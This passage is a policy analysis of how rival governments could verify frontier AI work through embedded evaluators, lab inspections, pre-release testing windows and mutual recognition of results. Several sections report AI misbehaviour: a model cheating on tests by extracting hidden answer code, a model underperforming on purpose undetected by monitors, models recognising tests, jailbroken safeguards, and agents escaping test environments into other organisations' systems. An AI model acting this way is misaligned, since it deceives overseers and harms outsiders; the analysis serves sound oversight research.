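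*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has admitted that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time. METR takes no payment for its assessments, which eases the concern about its ties to AI companies but not the concerns about staffing and continued access. Inspectors sent by a rival government would be independent of the company, but they could still be expelled.

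### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are narrower. The terms below come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the statements collected in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

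| Assessor | People and time | What they see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, some researchers | Two reports, after redaction |
| METR | One assessment, with a second agreed in outline | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Independent findings, after redaction |
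| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected alignment tests; safety documents | One report, after redaction, with nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model | Model internals during training | Findings as the work proceeds, though it is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

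(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and a score tells it how well it did.)

Some terms protect the evaluators. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce can request more access during its work and will report which requests OpenAI approved or declined. It can appeal to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also get the unredacted report.

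The evaluators also face restrictions. Each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but regards the scheme as a retreat from Altman's promise.

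Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessor groups seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The rule about employees is the most worrying restriction, because a worker who has seen a violation is unlikely to report it if the employer has to be told first.

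### The White House deadlines

Six American companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an AI accord with President Trump on 29 September. It had no deadlines until the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December. By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an external auditor, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies are also to announce how they will introduce controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and each "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

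Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have a start date but no finish date. Faisal (2026) noted in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the companies have no deadline for implementing the full safeguards, and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls should cover. The accord is voluntary and sets no clear penalty for missing a date.

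If a company hired its auditor on 31 December and the work took as long as METR's at Anthropic, the report would arrive in late March. The board committees would have held their reviews without it about eight weeks earlier. B would learn little even from a prompt audit, since the accord gives foreign governments no access to the results. But six companies would at least have learned how to let an outsider in, and B could later ask to be let in too.

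### Whole-lab inspection by rival governments

Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, propose to go much further. Both work at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. They want American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, to enforce a joint slowdown. Put in order, the plan runs roughly like this:

1. After some political shock, one government restricts AI development at home, places inspectors in its own companies and offers the other a reciprocal audit.
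2. The companies give foreign inspectors read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips are doing. Most companies already collect these, down to employees' keystrokes.
3. Inspectors also work on site at offices and data centres, where they can question staff and examine hardware.
4. AI agents, either the company's own or trusted outside ones, search the records for possible violations, and people follow up.
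5. Inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they are forbidden research.
6. Both governments audit chip makers' production and sales, and compare the totals with the chips they have been shown.

Inspectors could then enforce detailed rules, such as limits on how long AI agents work unsupervised or a ban on agents starting training runs. They could also measure a model before and after post-training, and permit post-training only on certain subjects, such as medicine or resistance to misuse. Choussat and Khoja say that none of this needs a new invention, and that it could allow years for developing better tools.

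Harack and colleagues consider rules on data-centre computation unverifiable today, partly because they deliberately assume the worst. They assume, for example, that a treaty might cover AI used by armies and intelligence agencies, and that developers can spread training across many small data centres. Choussat and Khoja focus mostly on commercial laboratories and large clusters, where an inspector with a login could see a great deal this year.

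### Whether people alone are enough

Letting inspectors in could expose trade secrets, but Choussat and Khoja argue that a rival would gain little it could not already take. Employees change jobs and publish research, and a determined state can bribe insiders or break into networks.

The companies don't act as if this were true. Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence from a public report to keep it from competitors. Stealing is also slow and patchy compared with reading the whole archive. Choussat and Khoja end by comparing AI inspectors with Soviet and American ones, but the comparison weakens their case. Those inspectors counted covered warheads without learning how to build one, whereas an AI company's work logs are close to being the design. A better reply would be that if both countries really are slowing down, a stolen method is worth less, because the thief can't use it at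 scale without its own resident inspectors noticing. That holds only if there are no hidden data centres.

Each login created for an inspector also gives attackers another way in. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, one in which attackers stole a key to some public AI models and a later one in which attackers probed its systems at length. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A treaty inspectorate holding credentials for every leading laboratory would be a far more attractive target. Choussat and Khoja limit inspectors to read-only access, which should prevent them from sabotaging a training run but not from copying data. Using the company's own AI agents to search its records is also awkward, since inspectors would be relying on the inspected side's software to find that side's violations.

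They say little about staffing beyond the help from AI. Staffing one desk around the clock takes about five people, allowing for holidays. If each country had six companies to watch and each company needed ten such desks across its offices and data centres, each government would have to send 300 inspectors. The Iran nuclear deal allowed for up to 150 for the whole country. Inspectors could read the night's logs in the morning, so many of the desks could be empty at night and a hundred people might be enough. The inspectors would still need to understand frontier training well enough to tell a disguised capability run from a safety experiment, and most people with that expertise are employed by the companies. Money seems less of a constraint, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

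Inspectors could still miss a site that nobody has shown them. Choussat and Khoja argue that so few firms make advanced chips that auditing those firms would reveal how many chips exist, with satellite images and electricity use as a further check. Counting the chips is a separate task, and the method depends on accurate records of chips already sold. It is also weakest for post-training, which could be done on a smaller hidden cluster.

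The claim that no new technology is needed is therefore true for declared sites if both governments accept the loss of secrets, but true for undeclared sites only to the extent that the chip records are reliable. This verification would still give A and B a good deal more than an incident hotline, and they could have it within months of deciding to.

### When access fails

Lateness is the easiest failure to spot. The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia barred American inspectors in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February. When the treaty expired in February 2026, neither side's missiles had been inspected for almost six years. The reason for the delay was sound at first, as it often is. An AI company could cite a security review or a busy launch week, and a short delay would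 be enough, since a post-training run can be done in 12 days. B needs a deadline like the one in the Iran deal, but much shorter, after which a delay counts as a refusal.

Partial access is harder to recognise because the inspectors are in the building and the arrangement seems to be working. However, they see only the models they know to ask about. Access may have narrowed if an evaluator's requests are granted readily at first and then start to be declined, or if staff talk only with a manager present. Transluce's plan to publish its declined requests would let outsiders see such a pattern, and A and B could require their inspectors to publish theirs.

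Another problem is that outsiders cannot read the evaluator's full report. In late November, a committee of the British parliament asked Anthropic about the passages missing from METR's assessment. In a letter of 4 December, the company's head for the UK and Ireland declined to supply the full report or the omitted information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). Britain is a friendly country whose AI Security Institute already works with Anthropic, so B would fare worse unless the treaty required the complete report to go to both governments automatically.

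Confidential inspections could still work between states, since B's government could act on a report that its public never sees. But B's inspectors might find a violation that they cannot describe to other countries without revealing A's methods. If A misses a deadline for access, however, B can announce it without revealing anything secret.

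## Testing a model before and after its release

Once evaluators have access to a model, a reasonably thorough evaluation takes about three weeks. In 2025 and early 2026, companies typically gave them about one week. Better preparation and more staff would close much of that gap. But some of what A and B would want to know takes months to find out, and some can't be learned before release.

### One evaluation from start to finish

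Suppose a company in A hands a new model to A's government testing body. The evaluation then goes roughly like this:

| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The company supplies logins and documents | Hours, if a contract exists |
| Set-up | Evaluators connect the model to their test software and fix what breaks | 1 to 3 days |
| Automated tests | The model answers question sets and attempts simulated tasks | Hours to a week |
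| Expert probing | Specialists try to get dangerous help from the model or defeat its safeguards | Hours to several weeks |
| Human studies | Researchers compare people working with and without the model | Months |
| Analysis | Evaluators read transcripts and look for cheating and faulty tests | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Company comment | The company checks the draft report for secrets and errors | Days |

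The times for access, set-up, analysis and comment are rough estimates.

A testing body can get access to a model quickly only because it has already completed the slower step of agreeing a contract that covers secrecy and security. The US body, CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, since refusals would hide the model's capabilities. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final version and one without safeguards, along with the model's unedited reasoning, a guide to OpenAI's software framework and updated answers to a questionnaire on risk.

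Set-up errors can survive into published results. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and corrected its scores on a set of medical tests 19 days later, because it had configured them wrongly. The correction appears in the change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). (A *system card* is the safety report that a company publishes with a model.)

Automated tests are fast because evaluators can run many copies of a model at once. The UK's AISI tested GPT-5.5 on a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). If one attempt took the model ten hours (an invented figure), ten attempts would take over four days in sequence but ten hours in parallel.

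Expert probing is harder to schedule, because nobody knows how long the experts will need to succeed. AISI's specialists needed six hours to find a *universal jailbreak* for GPT-5.5, a technique that gets past the safeguards for many kinds of forbidden request. If they had found nothing in that time, they would have learned very little. Suppose specialists find such a jailbreak at random, on average once every 40 hours of work. The chance of finding none in *t* hours is then e^(−*t*/40), which is 86% for six hours, 37% for a 40-hour week and 5% for three such weeks. A short test can therefore reveal weak safeguards if the experts are lucky, but it can't show that safeguards are strong.

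Some questions require human volunteers. To learn whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, researchers give one group the model and another group only internet search, then compare how many succeed. If 20% would succeed without the model and 40% with it, the study needs about 80 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting 160 people and supervising weeks of laboratory work takes months, and by then the company has probably replaced the model.

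Evaluators can do part of this work in advance. OpenAI had 12 experts with PhDs answer 156 questions about laboratory procedures that had gone wrong, and set a warning line at 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Evaluators can quickly give the same test to any later model, and Astra scored 48.4%. This is worrying because it shows that Astra answers such questions better than most experts do, but it doesn't establish that a novice with Astra would succeed.

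Analysis and company comment can take longer than the testing. METR closed the assessment period for its review of four companies on 16 March this year, but the report came out on 19 May. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the staff checked only for confidential information and that none of its conclusions changed. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. A and B would need a firm time limit on company comment, or a company could hold back a bad report until after launch.

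Without a human study, the evaluation takes about three weeks if automated tests and expert probing run side by side for one week and analysis takes another.

### How much time companies have allowed

The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected every documented window up to April 2026, using Claude to do the research and then spot-checking it. Most of the figures come from system cards and METR's reports. The entries since the start of 2025 are:

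| Model | Released | Evaluator | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | Apr 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work, starting 4 weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | AISI | Less than 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
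| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | CAISI | 1 week, with at least 2 to 3 days of expert probing |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The median testing window is about a week, and neither government body got more than eight days. Companies often don't disclose how long testers had, so the list may not be representative. The EU's code of practice says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks. Only METR's access to GPT-5 began that long before release, and it is unclear whether it lasted until the release.

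A short testing window can leave evaluators without enough time to assess a model, as happened to Apollo Research with Opus 4.6. Apollo received one version of the model on 24 January and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo judged that it would need significant time to develop the necessary experiments, so it gave no formal assessment. This was more useful than a weak assessment, which readers could have mistaken for approval.

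A company can also refuse pre-release testing altogether. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September, but Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the first time it had excluded the institute from pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The decision may be connected to Anthropic's recent admission that AI agents under test had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. After the admission, Anthropic paused some outside cybersecurity evaluations and tightened its containment, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cautions that this may be a one-off decision rather than a policy. But AISI could not require access, because companies provide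 it voluntarily.

Outside evaluators who get access well before a model's release can still start weeks after the company's staff begin using it. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour internal review, according to hugobowne's notes on the system card. Selected partners got access about six weeks later, so an outside evaluator who started a week before them would have been about five weeks behind Anthropic's staff. The 24-hour review is still encouraging, because it means a company can run some kind of check before internal use without much delay.

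### The American window of up to 30 days

The US government offered companies a longer test in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a process with these steps:

1. The agencies write a classified test of hacking ability and set a threshold on it.
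2. A developer asks whether its model exceeds the threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides.
3. If the model does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose which partners get early access.

An unsigned draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Thirty days would fit the three-week evaluation above and leave about a week to retest after a fix.

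The 30-day review window in Trump's AI order is a maximum. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that a company doesn't have to wait the full month, or hold a model back until the government finishes its review. The order also rules out any compulsory licence or approval, and companies can decline to take part.

The window starts usefully early because it is counted back from the release to partners, not the public release. Partners got GPT-5.6 on 26 June, so a full 30-day window would have begun on 27 May, 43 days before the public got the model.

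The agencies met their 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). An official confirmed only that it was final and that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day (CBS News, 2026, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The government still hadn't published it by 10 September (CBS News, 2026).

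There is good reason to keep a test of hacking ability secret, since a developer who knows the questions can train for them. But under this arrangement the NSA's director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency would catch its mistakes. It suggests bringing in federally funded research centres that do classified work. An extra assessor would add time, but these centres already have the secure buildings and staff.

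For B, the secrecy is a more basic problem. If the United States were A, B would not know the questions, the threshold, or which models had exceeded it, so it could not check whether A had applied the test fairly. The process also covers only hacking. A model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would never meet the threshold.

### The EU's power to demand access

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model without the company's invitation. It can do so when the company's documents don't settle whether the model complies with the law, or to investigate a serious risk to the EU, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The office can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, by a deadline it sets. Since August 2026, the Commission has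 been able to fine a company that refuses access. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act also requires a developer to tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10^25 operations of training compute. Developers usually know this before training ends, so the AI Office could prepare its tests during training.

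The Act sets no deadline for finishing an evaluation and does not require one before release. The Commission has also negotiated access to models, and on 1 June it confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). By then selected customers had been using the preview for about eight weeks, although the Commission did not yet have the power to fine.

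A treaty between A and B could borrow the duty to notify and the power to demand access from the EU system, and a window before partner release from the American one.

### How many models are under test at once

The average number of models being tested at once equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by how long each test takes. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a flagship about every 19 days this year, so if each test took 30 days, an average of 30/19, or about 1.6, models would be under test at once. The larger group of American and Chinese companies released a flagship every six days, which would raise the average to five.

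| Length of each test | Models at once, one every 19 days | Models at once, one every 6 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 21 days | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 30 days | 1.6 | 5 |
| 120 days, with a human study | 6.3 | 20 |

This staffing estimate assumes that one full evaluation needs 20 people working throughout, five each on hacking, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, and safeguards. It also assumes that staff spend 60% of their working time on live evaluations and the rest on leave, training and writing new tests. Each evaluation therefore needs about 33 employees (20/0.6). An average of 1.6 models at once would require about 53 employees, and five at once would require about 167.

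Averages understate the testing capacity needed, because releases cluster. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, and Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. If each had undergone a 30-day test ending on its release date, evaluators would have been testing all three between 23 August and 1 September.

### When the evaluator runs out of time

OpenAI has proposed a rule for when a government can't evaluate a model in time. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, marked up the proposal line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology. OpenAI's proposal would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. Congress would set a deadline for the evaluation. If CAISI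 missed it for lack of staff, hardware or other resources, the developer could release the model without penalty.

The case for this rule is that an agency could otherwise stop a product by being slow, without having to justify the decision. OpenAI also wants the duty to begin only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. Khan objects that the rule is weakest when the evaluator is busiest.

Queueing theory gives a sense of how weak. Suppose that each test takes 30 days, the deadline is also 30 days, and models arrive at random times. A model that arrives when every team is busy then goes out untested. The share of such models (from the Erlang B formula, which telephone engineers use to work out how many calls will find every line engaged) would be:

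| Full teams | Untested, one model every 19 days | Untested, one model every 6 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 83% |
| 2 | 33% | 68% |
| 3 | 15% | 53% |
| 4 | 5% | 40% |
| 5 | 2% | 28% |
| 8 | Under 0.1% | 7% |

More than a quarter of models escape testing when the agency has five teams and an average of five models under test, even though it has one team per model on average. To keep that share below 10%, it needs four teams at the slower rate and eight at the faster one, or about 133 and 267 employees. At an assumed $400,000 per person, including computing and secure offices, this costs $53 million or $107 million a year.

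These sums are affordable. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, though CAISI would also have other duties. Computing is a fairly small part of the cost. Khan sees hiring as the harder problem, because AI companies can pay experts more.

A developer could also overload a testing body, for instance by submitting three models in the same week. The danger is greater under a treaty, because a government could underfund its own testing body and let every model through on a technicality while claiming to have kept the agreement.

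Khan suggests either matching funding to the number of evaluations or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. The extension looks like the better default for A and B. When four teams are all busy, one comes free after about a week on average, so a two-week extension would usually be long enough to finish the test. The extension needs an end date because B's evaluators might otherwise delay A's products for commercial reasons.

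### Full tests for some versions and lighter checks for the rest

The calculations so far include only flagships, but companies also update models between flagship releases. Suppose each flagship gets three updates before its successor arrives. If a flagship comes out every 19 days and every version gets a full 30-day test, an average of 6.3 versions would be under test at once, four times as many as with flagships alone. Waiting a month for release would also make the updates much less useful.

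The alternative is to give each update a two-day check and run a full test only if the check finds a significant change. If one update in ten needs the full test, the load falls to 2.4 models at once:

- 1.6 for the flagships
- 0.3 for the two-day checks
- 0.5 for the updates that go on to a full test

Whether this is safe depends on how large a change the short check can detect. Suppose the check has 200 questions and the old version scored 40%. Two equally capable versions will often score several points apart by chance. If a rise of five points triggers a full test, about 15% of unchanged updates will trigger one. If the trigger is ten points, only about 2% will, but the check will miss half of the updates whose true improvement is ten points. A longer automated check costs little and avoids most of these errors. With 1,000 questions, a five-point trigger produces a false alarm only about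 1% of the time.

Evaluators should compare each update with the last fully tested version, not the previous update. Otherwise a company could gain 30 points over ten updates of three points each without setting off the trigger.

They also need triggers other than a change in score. On 29 September, 26 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a product called dots to its system card. Dots are agents that run around the clock on the existing Astra model. A check of the weights would have found nothing new, although such agents can do things a chatbot can't. Safeguards change as well. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that users at every access level can have it search source code for security flaws. That change may be sensible, since it helps people defend their software, but a test of the model's abilities would not detect it.

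The rule could therefore require a full test after a marked rise in any dangerous ability, and a targeted test after a change to the safeguards, the tools or the way the product runs. OpenAI's proposal also calls for clear thresholds for re-evaluation, but leaves others to set the figures. A and B could also run full tests on a random tenth of the updates that pass the short check, to find out what it misses. That would add only about 0.4 to the number of models under test.

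### Models that outgrow their tests

More staff will not help if the tests no longer measure anything. METR found this with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. *Cheating* here means exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden strategy. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, depends enormously on how cheating counts:

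| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Too long for the tests to measure reliably |

If A and B had set a limit of 50 hours, A could have reported 11 hours and B 270 from the same transcripts. METR considers none of the figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models based on the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had shared. That is a reasonable way to form an opinion, but it is awkward in a treaty, where B wants to check the company's own scores.

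Long tasks are the scarcest part of the test. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a skilled person 16 hours or more. METR has since built a harder set, but it warned in November that models were becoming harder to measure. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will go from 27 hours to 160 hours, or a month of full-time work, in about nine months. Evaluators have to pay people to do such tasks to establish how long they take. Having three people do each of 20 month-long tasks would take 60 months of skilled labour, or five people working for a year, so evaluators who start only when they need the results will be too late.

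Other tests stop being useful because models master them or have already seen the material. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw, and used that one. OpenAI thinks such familiarity may have inflated the score, so it built a second version from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. This method works well for hacking because researchers constantly publish new flaws. Biology has no similar supply of new test material, so OpenAI had to obtain unpublished laboratory data from outside scientists. Even with that data, it found the warning lines hard to set and consulted 14 outside experts about them.

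Judgements about models near a risk threshold are also becoming less certain. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not cross the company's threshold for help with novel biological or chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

### Models that notice they are being tested

Evaluators assume that a model behaves in tests as it would in ordinary use. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary on Anthropic's documentation, quotes the company's finding that Opus 4.6 can often tell a test from real use, even when it doesn't mention this in its reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI had instructed the model to evade monitoring in most of these tests, so they don't show how often it would do so unprompted, but evaluators can no longer assume that they would notice deliberate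 underperformance.

A low score is weaker evidence than a high one. A model that completes a cyberattack in a test has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the ability, may have been given poor prompts, or may have held back. A and B's limit depends on low scores, which are the ones A will want to report. Giving evaluators more days with the model helps them improve their prompts, but it helps much less if the model holds back whenever it suspects a test.

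METR takes some comfort from Sol's misbehaviour because the model cheated openly and OpenAI caught and reported other incidents, so worse tendencies would probably have come to light too. If a later model showed far fewer such problems, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to hide them. It says that a test before release cannot show whether a model behaves well or hides its misbehaviour, and that evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR therefore prefers periodic assessments of a whole company to tests of one model at its launch. Resident evaluators are better placed than any visiting team to make such assessments, because they can read months of records of a model at work.

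### Testing after release

Some checks are only possible once the final product exists. After AISI found a jailbreak in GPT-5.5, OpenAI changed the safeguards and said that its own tests confirmed the fix. AISI could not verify the final configuration, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim. A retest might have been short, since the original search took six hours. A treaty could reserve the last two days before launch for retesting, with no further changes allowed, and let evaluators continue testing for a few weeks after launch.

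Testers who use the public version of a model face other obstacles. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 when it came out, because its safeguards refused some test prompts and sent others to the weaker Opus 4.8. A tester who did not notice the switch could have recorded Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's. Anthropic also required users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, so some evaluators withheld their private questions. B's evaluators would probably do the same if a company in A were keeping the prompts. After launch, they would need a separate connection to the model, one that shows which model gave each answer and does not store their questions.

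A and B could reasonably split their testing of a hosted model into two stages, because the company can still withdraw the model after release. They would run automated tests and have experts probe the model before release, then conduct human studies and check the final product afterward. With an open-weight model, they would have to finish all the important tests before the company published the weights, and test the model with its safeguards removed.

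## Accepting another country's test results

If only A and B are parties to their agreement, a new model needs at most two full tests, one by each government. Every further member that wants its own test adds another. Under *mutual recognition*, one country accepts another's test results without repeating the tests. Governments have used it for decades for chemicals and computer security products, but no government has to accept another's test of a frontier model.

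### What recognition saves

Suppose five countries each want a 30-day test of the same model before its release, and each test needs 20 evaluators, as in the earlier staffing estimate. They could take turns or all test at once. Or one could run the full test while the others each send five people to check its work for three days.

| Arrangement | Days until all five are satisfied | Full tests | Person-days of work |
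|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence | 150 | 5 | 3,000 |
| In parallel | 30 | 5 | 3,000 |
| One test and four spot checks | 33 | 1 | 660 |

Countries that test one after another can't keep pace with Anthropic's Opus line, which gets a new model every 57 days on average. Testing in parallel is three days faster than recognizing another country's results, so the main benefit of recognition is that it cuts staff work by 78%. The company also has to give fewer outsiders access to an unreleased model, so its secrets could leak from fewer places.

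Staff freed by accepting another country's results could test other models. If the five countries have 100 evaluators between them and all test the same model, they finish one model a month. If each country instead tests a different model and spot-checks the other four, they finish five in 33 days. American and Chinese companies release a flagship model about every six days, or five in 30 days, so the five countries would almost keep up.

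But one bad test can mislead every country that accepts its result. Under European Union rules, a car approved by one member state can go on sale in all of them. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution only during it, and the cars' approvals held across the Union for years. Researchers in the United States found the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring emissions on the road. Some AI models can also tell a test from ordinary use. If one behaves better when tested, a spot check that repeats part of the original test would miss the problem too. At least one of the four checking countries should therefore check the model in a different way.

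### How it works for chemicals and security products

A pesticide maker would once have had to repeat the same toxicity studies for several governments. In 1981 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted a rule called the Mutual Acceptance of Data. Under this rule, every member must accept data from a laboratory that follows the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice. In 2019 the OECD estimated that its work on chemicals saved governments and companies more than €300 million a year.

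The Common Criteria are a shared rulebook for testing the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. American, Canadian and European agencies began merging their national rulebooks in 1993, and five countries agreed in 1998 to accept one another's certificates. About thirty countries now take part.

| | Chemicals | Security products |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the laboratories | A national authority inspects them and audits individual studies | A national body accredits them, and a certification body oversees each evaluation |
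| Who checks the national authorities | Inspectors from other members visit about once a decade and watch an inspection | Experts from other members follow trial evaluations, then return about every five years |
| Time to build | 3 years to the first rule, 11 to binding rules on inspection | 5 years to the first arrangement |
| What members must accept | Test data | Certificates, mostly at the lower levels |
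| What members may refuse | Another country's conclusions from the data | Most higher-level certificates, and products for classified information |

Both arrangements took years because governments had to learn to trust one another's laboratories. They had reason to be careful, because in the 1970s American inspectors discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, one of the country's largest testing companies, had fabricated safety studies. The OECD's principles were partly a response. The principles deal mostly with records, staff and archives, so that an inspector can later reconstruct what a laboratory did.

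The chemicals rule lets each government draw its own conclusions. The EU withdrew its approval for the weedkiller atrazine in 2004, but American farmers still spray it. A and B could likewise agree to accept each other's scores but decide for themselves what score is too high. That would avoid the hardest political argument, though it wouldn't settle whether A may release a model that B considers dangerous.

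Recognition is weakest for the tests that matter most to national security. The Common Criteria have seven assurance levels. At the lowest, evaluators check little more than whether a product does what its documents describe. At the higher levels, skilled attackers study the design and try to break in, so the result depends on their skill. Until 2014, members accepted one another's certificates up to level 4. They then lowered the general limit to level 2, keeping level 4 only for product types with detailed common tests written by an international group. A member may also refuse any certificate when it wants a product to protect classified information.

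A smaller group of European countries went further and accepted each other's certificates at the highest levels for smart cards and similar devices. Their laboratories shared information about attacks and scored each successful one using the same points system, based on the time, skill, equipment and inside knowledge it required. An EU-wide scheme is now replacing theirs. AI evaluators could score jailbreaks in the same way, so that "our experts broke the safeguards in six hours" would mean roughly the same thing in two countries. They would first need a good deal of shared practice, and the European laboratories had an advantage because smart cards change slowly.

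A chemical doesn't change, so a toxicity study from 1995 still describes the same substance. A Common Criteria certificate, however, covers only one version of a product. If the maker changes the product, the certification body decides whether a short report on the changes is enough or the laboratory has to evaluate it again. AI companies change their models so often that recognizing another country's test results would require the same kind of decision within days.

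### The Network's three joint exercises

The closest thing to a trial of mutual recognition for AI is a series of joint tests by the Network, the group of ten government testing bodies that wrote the best-practice guide. The Network took its present name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

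| Exercise | Participants | Models | Tasks and languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Led by the US, the UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages |
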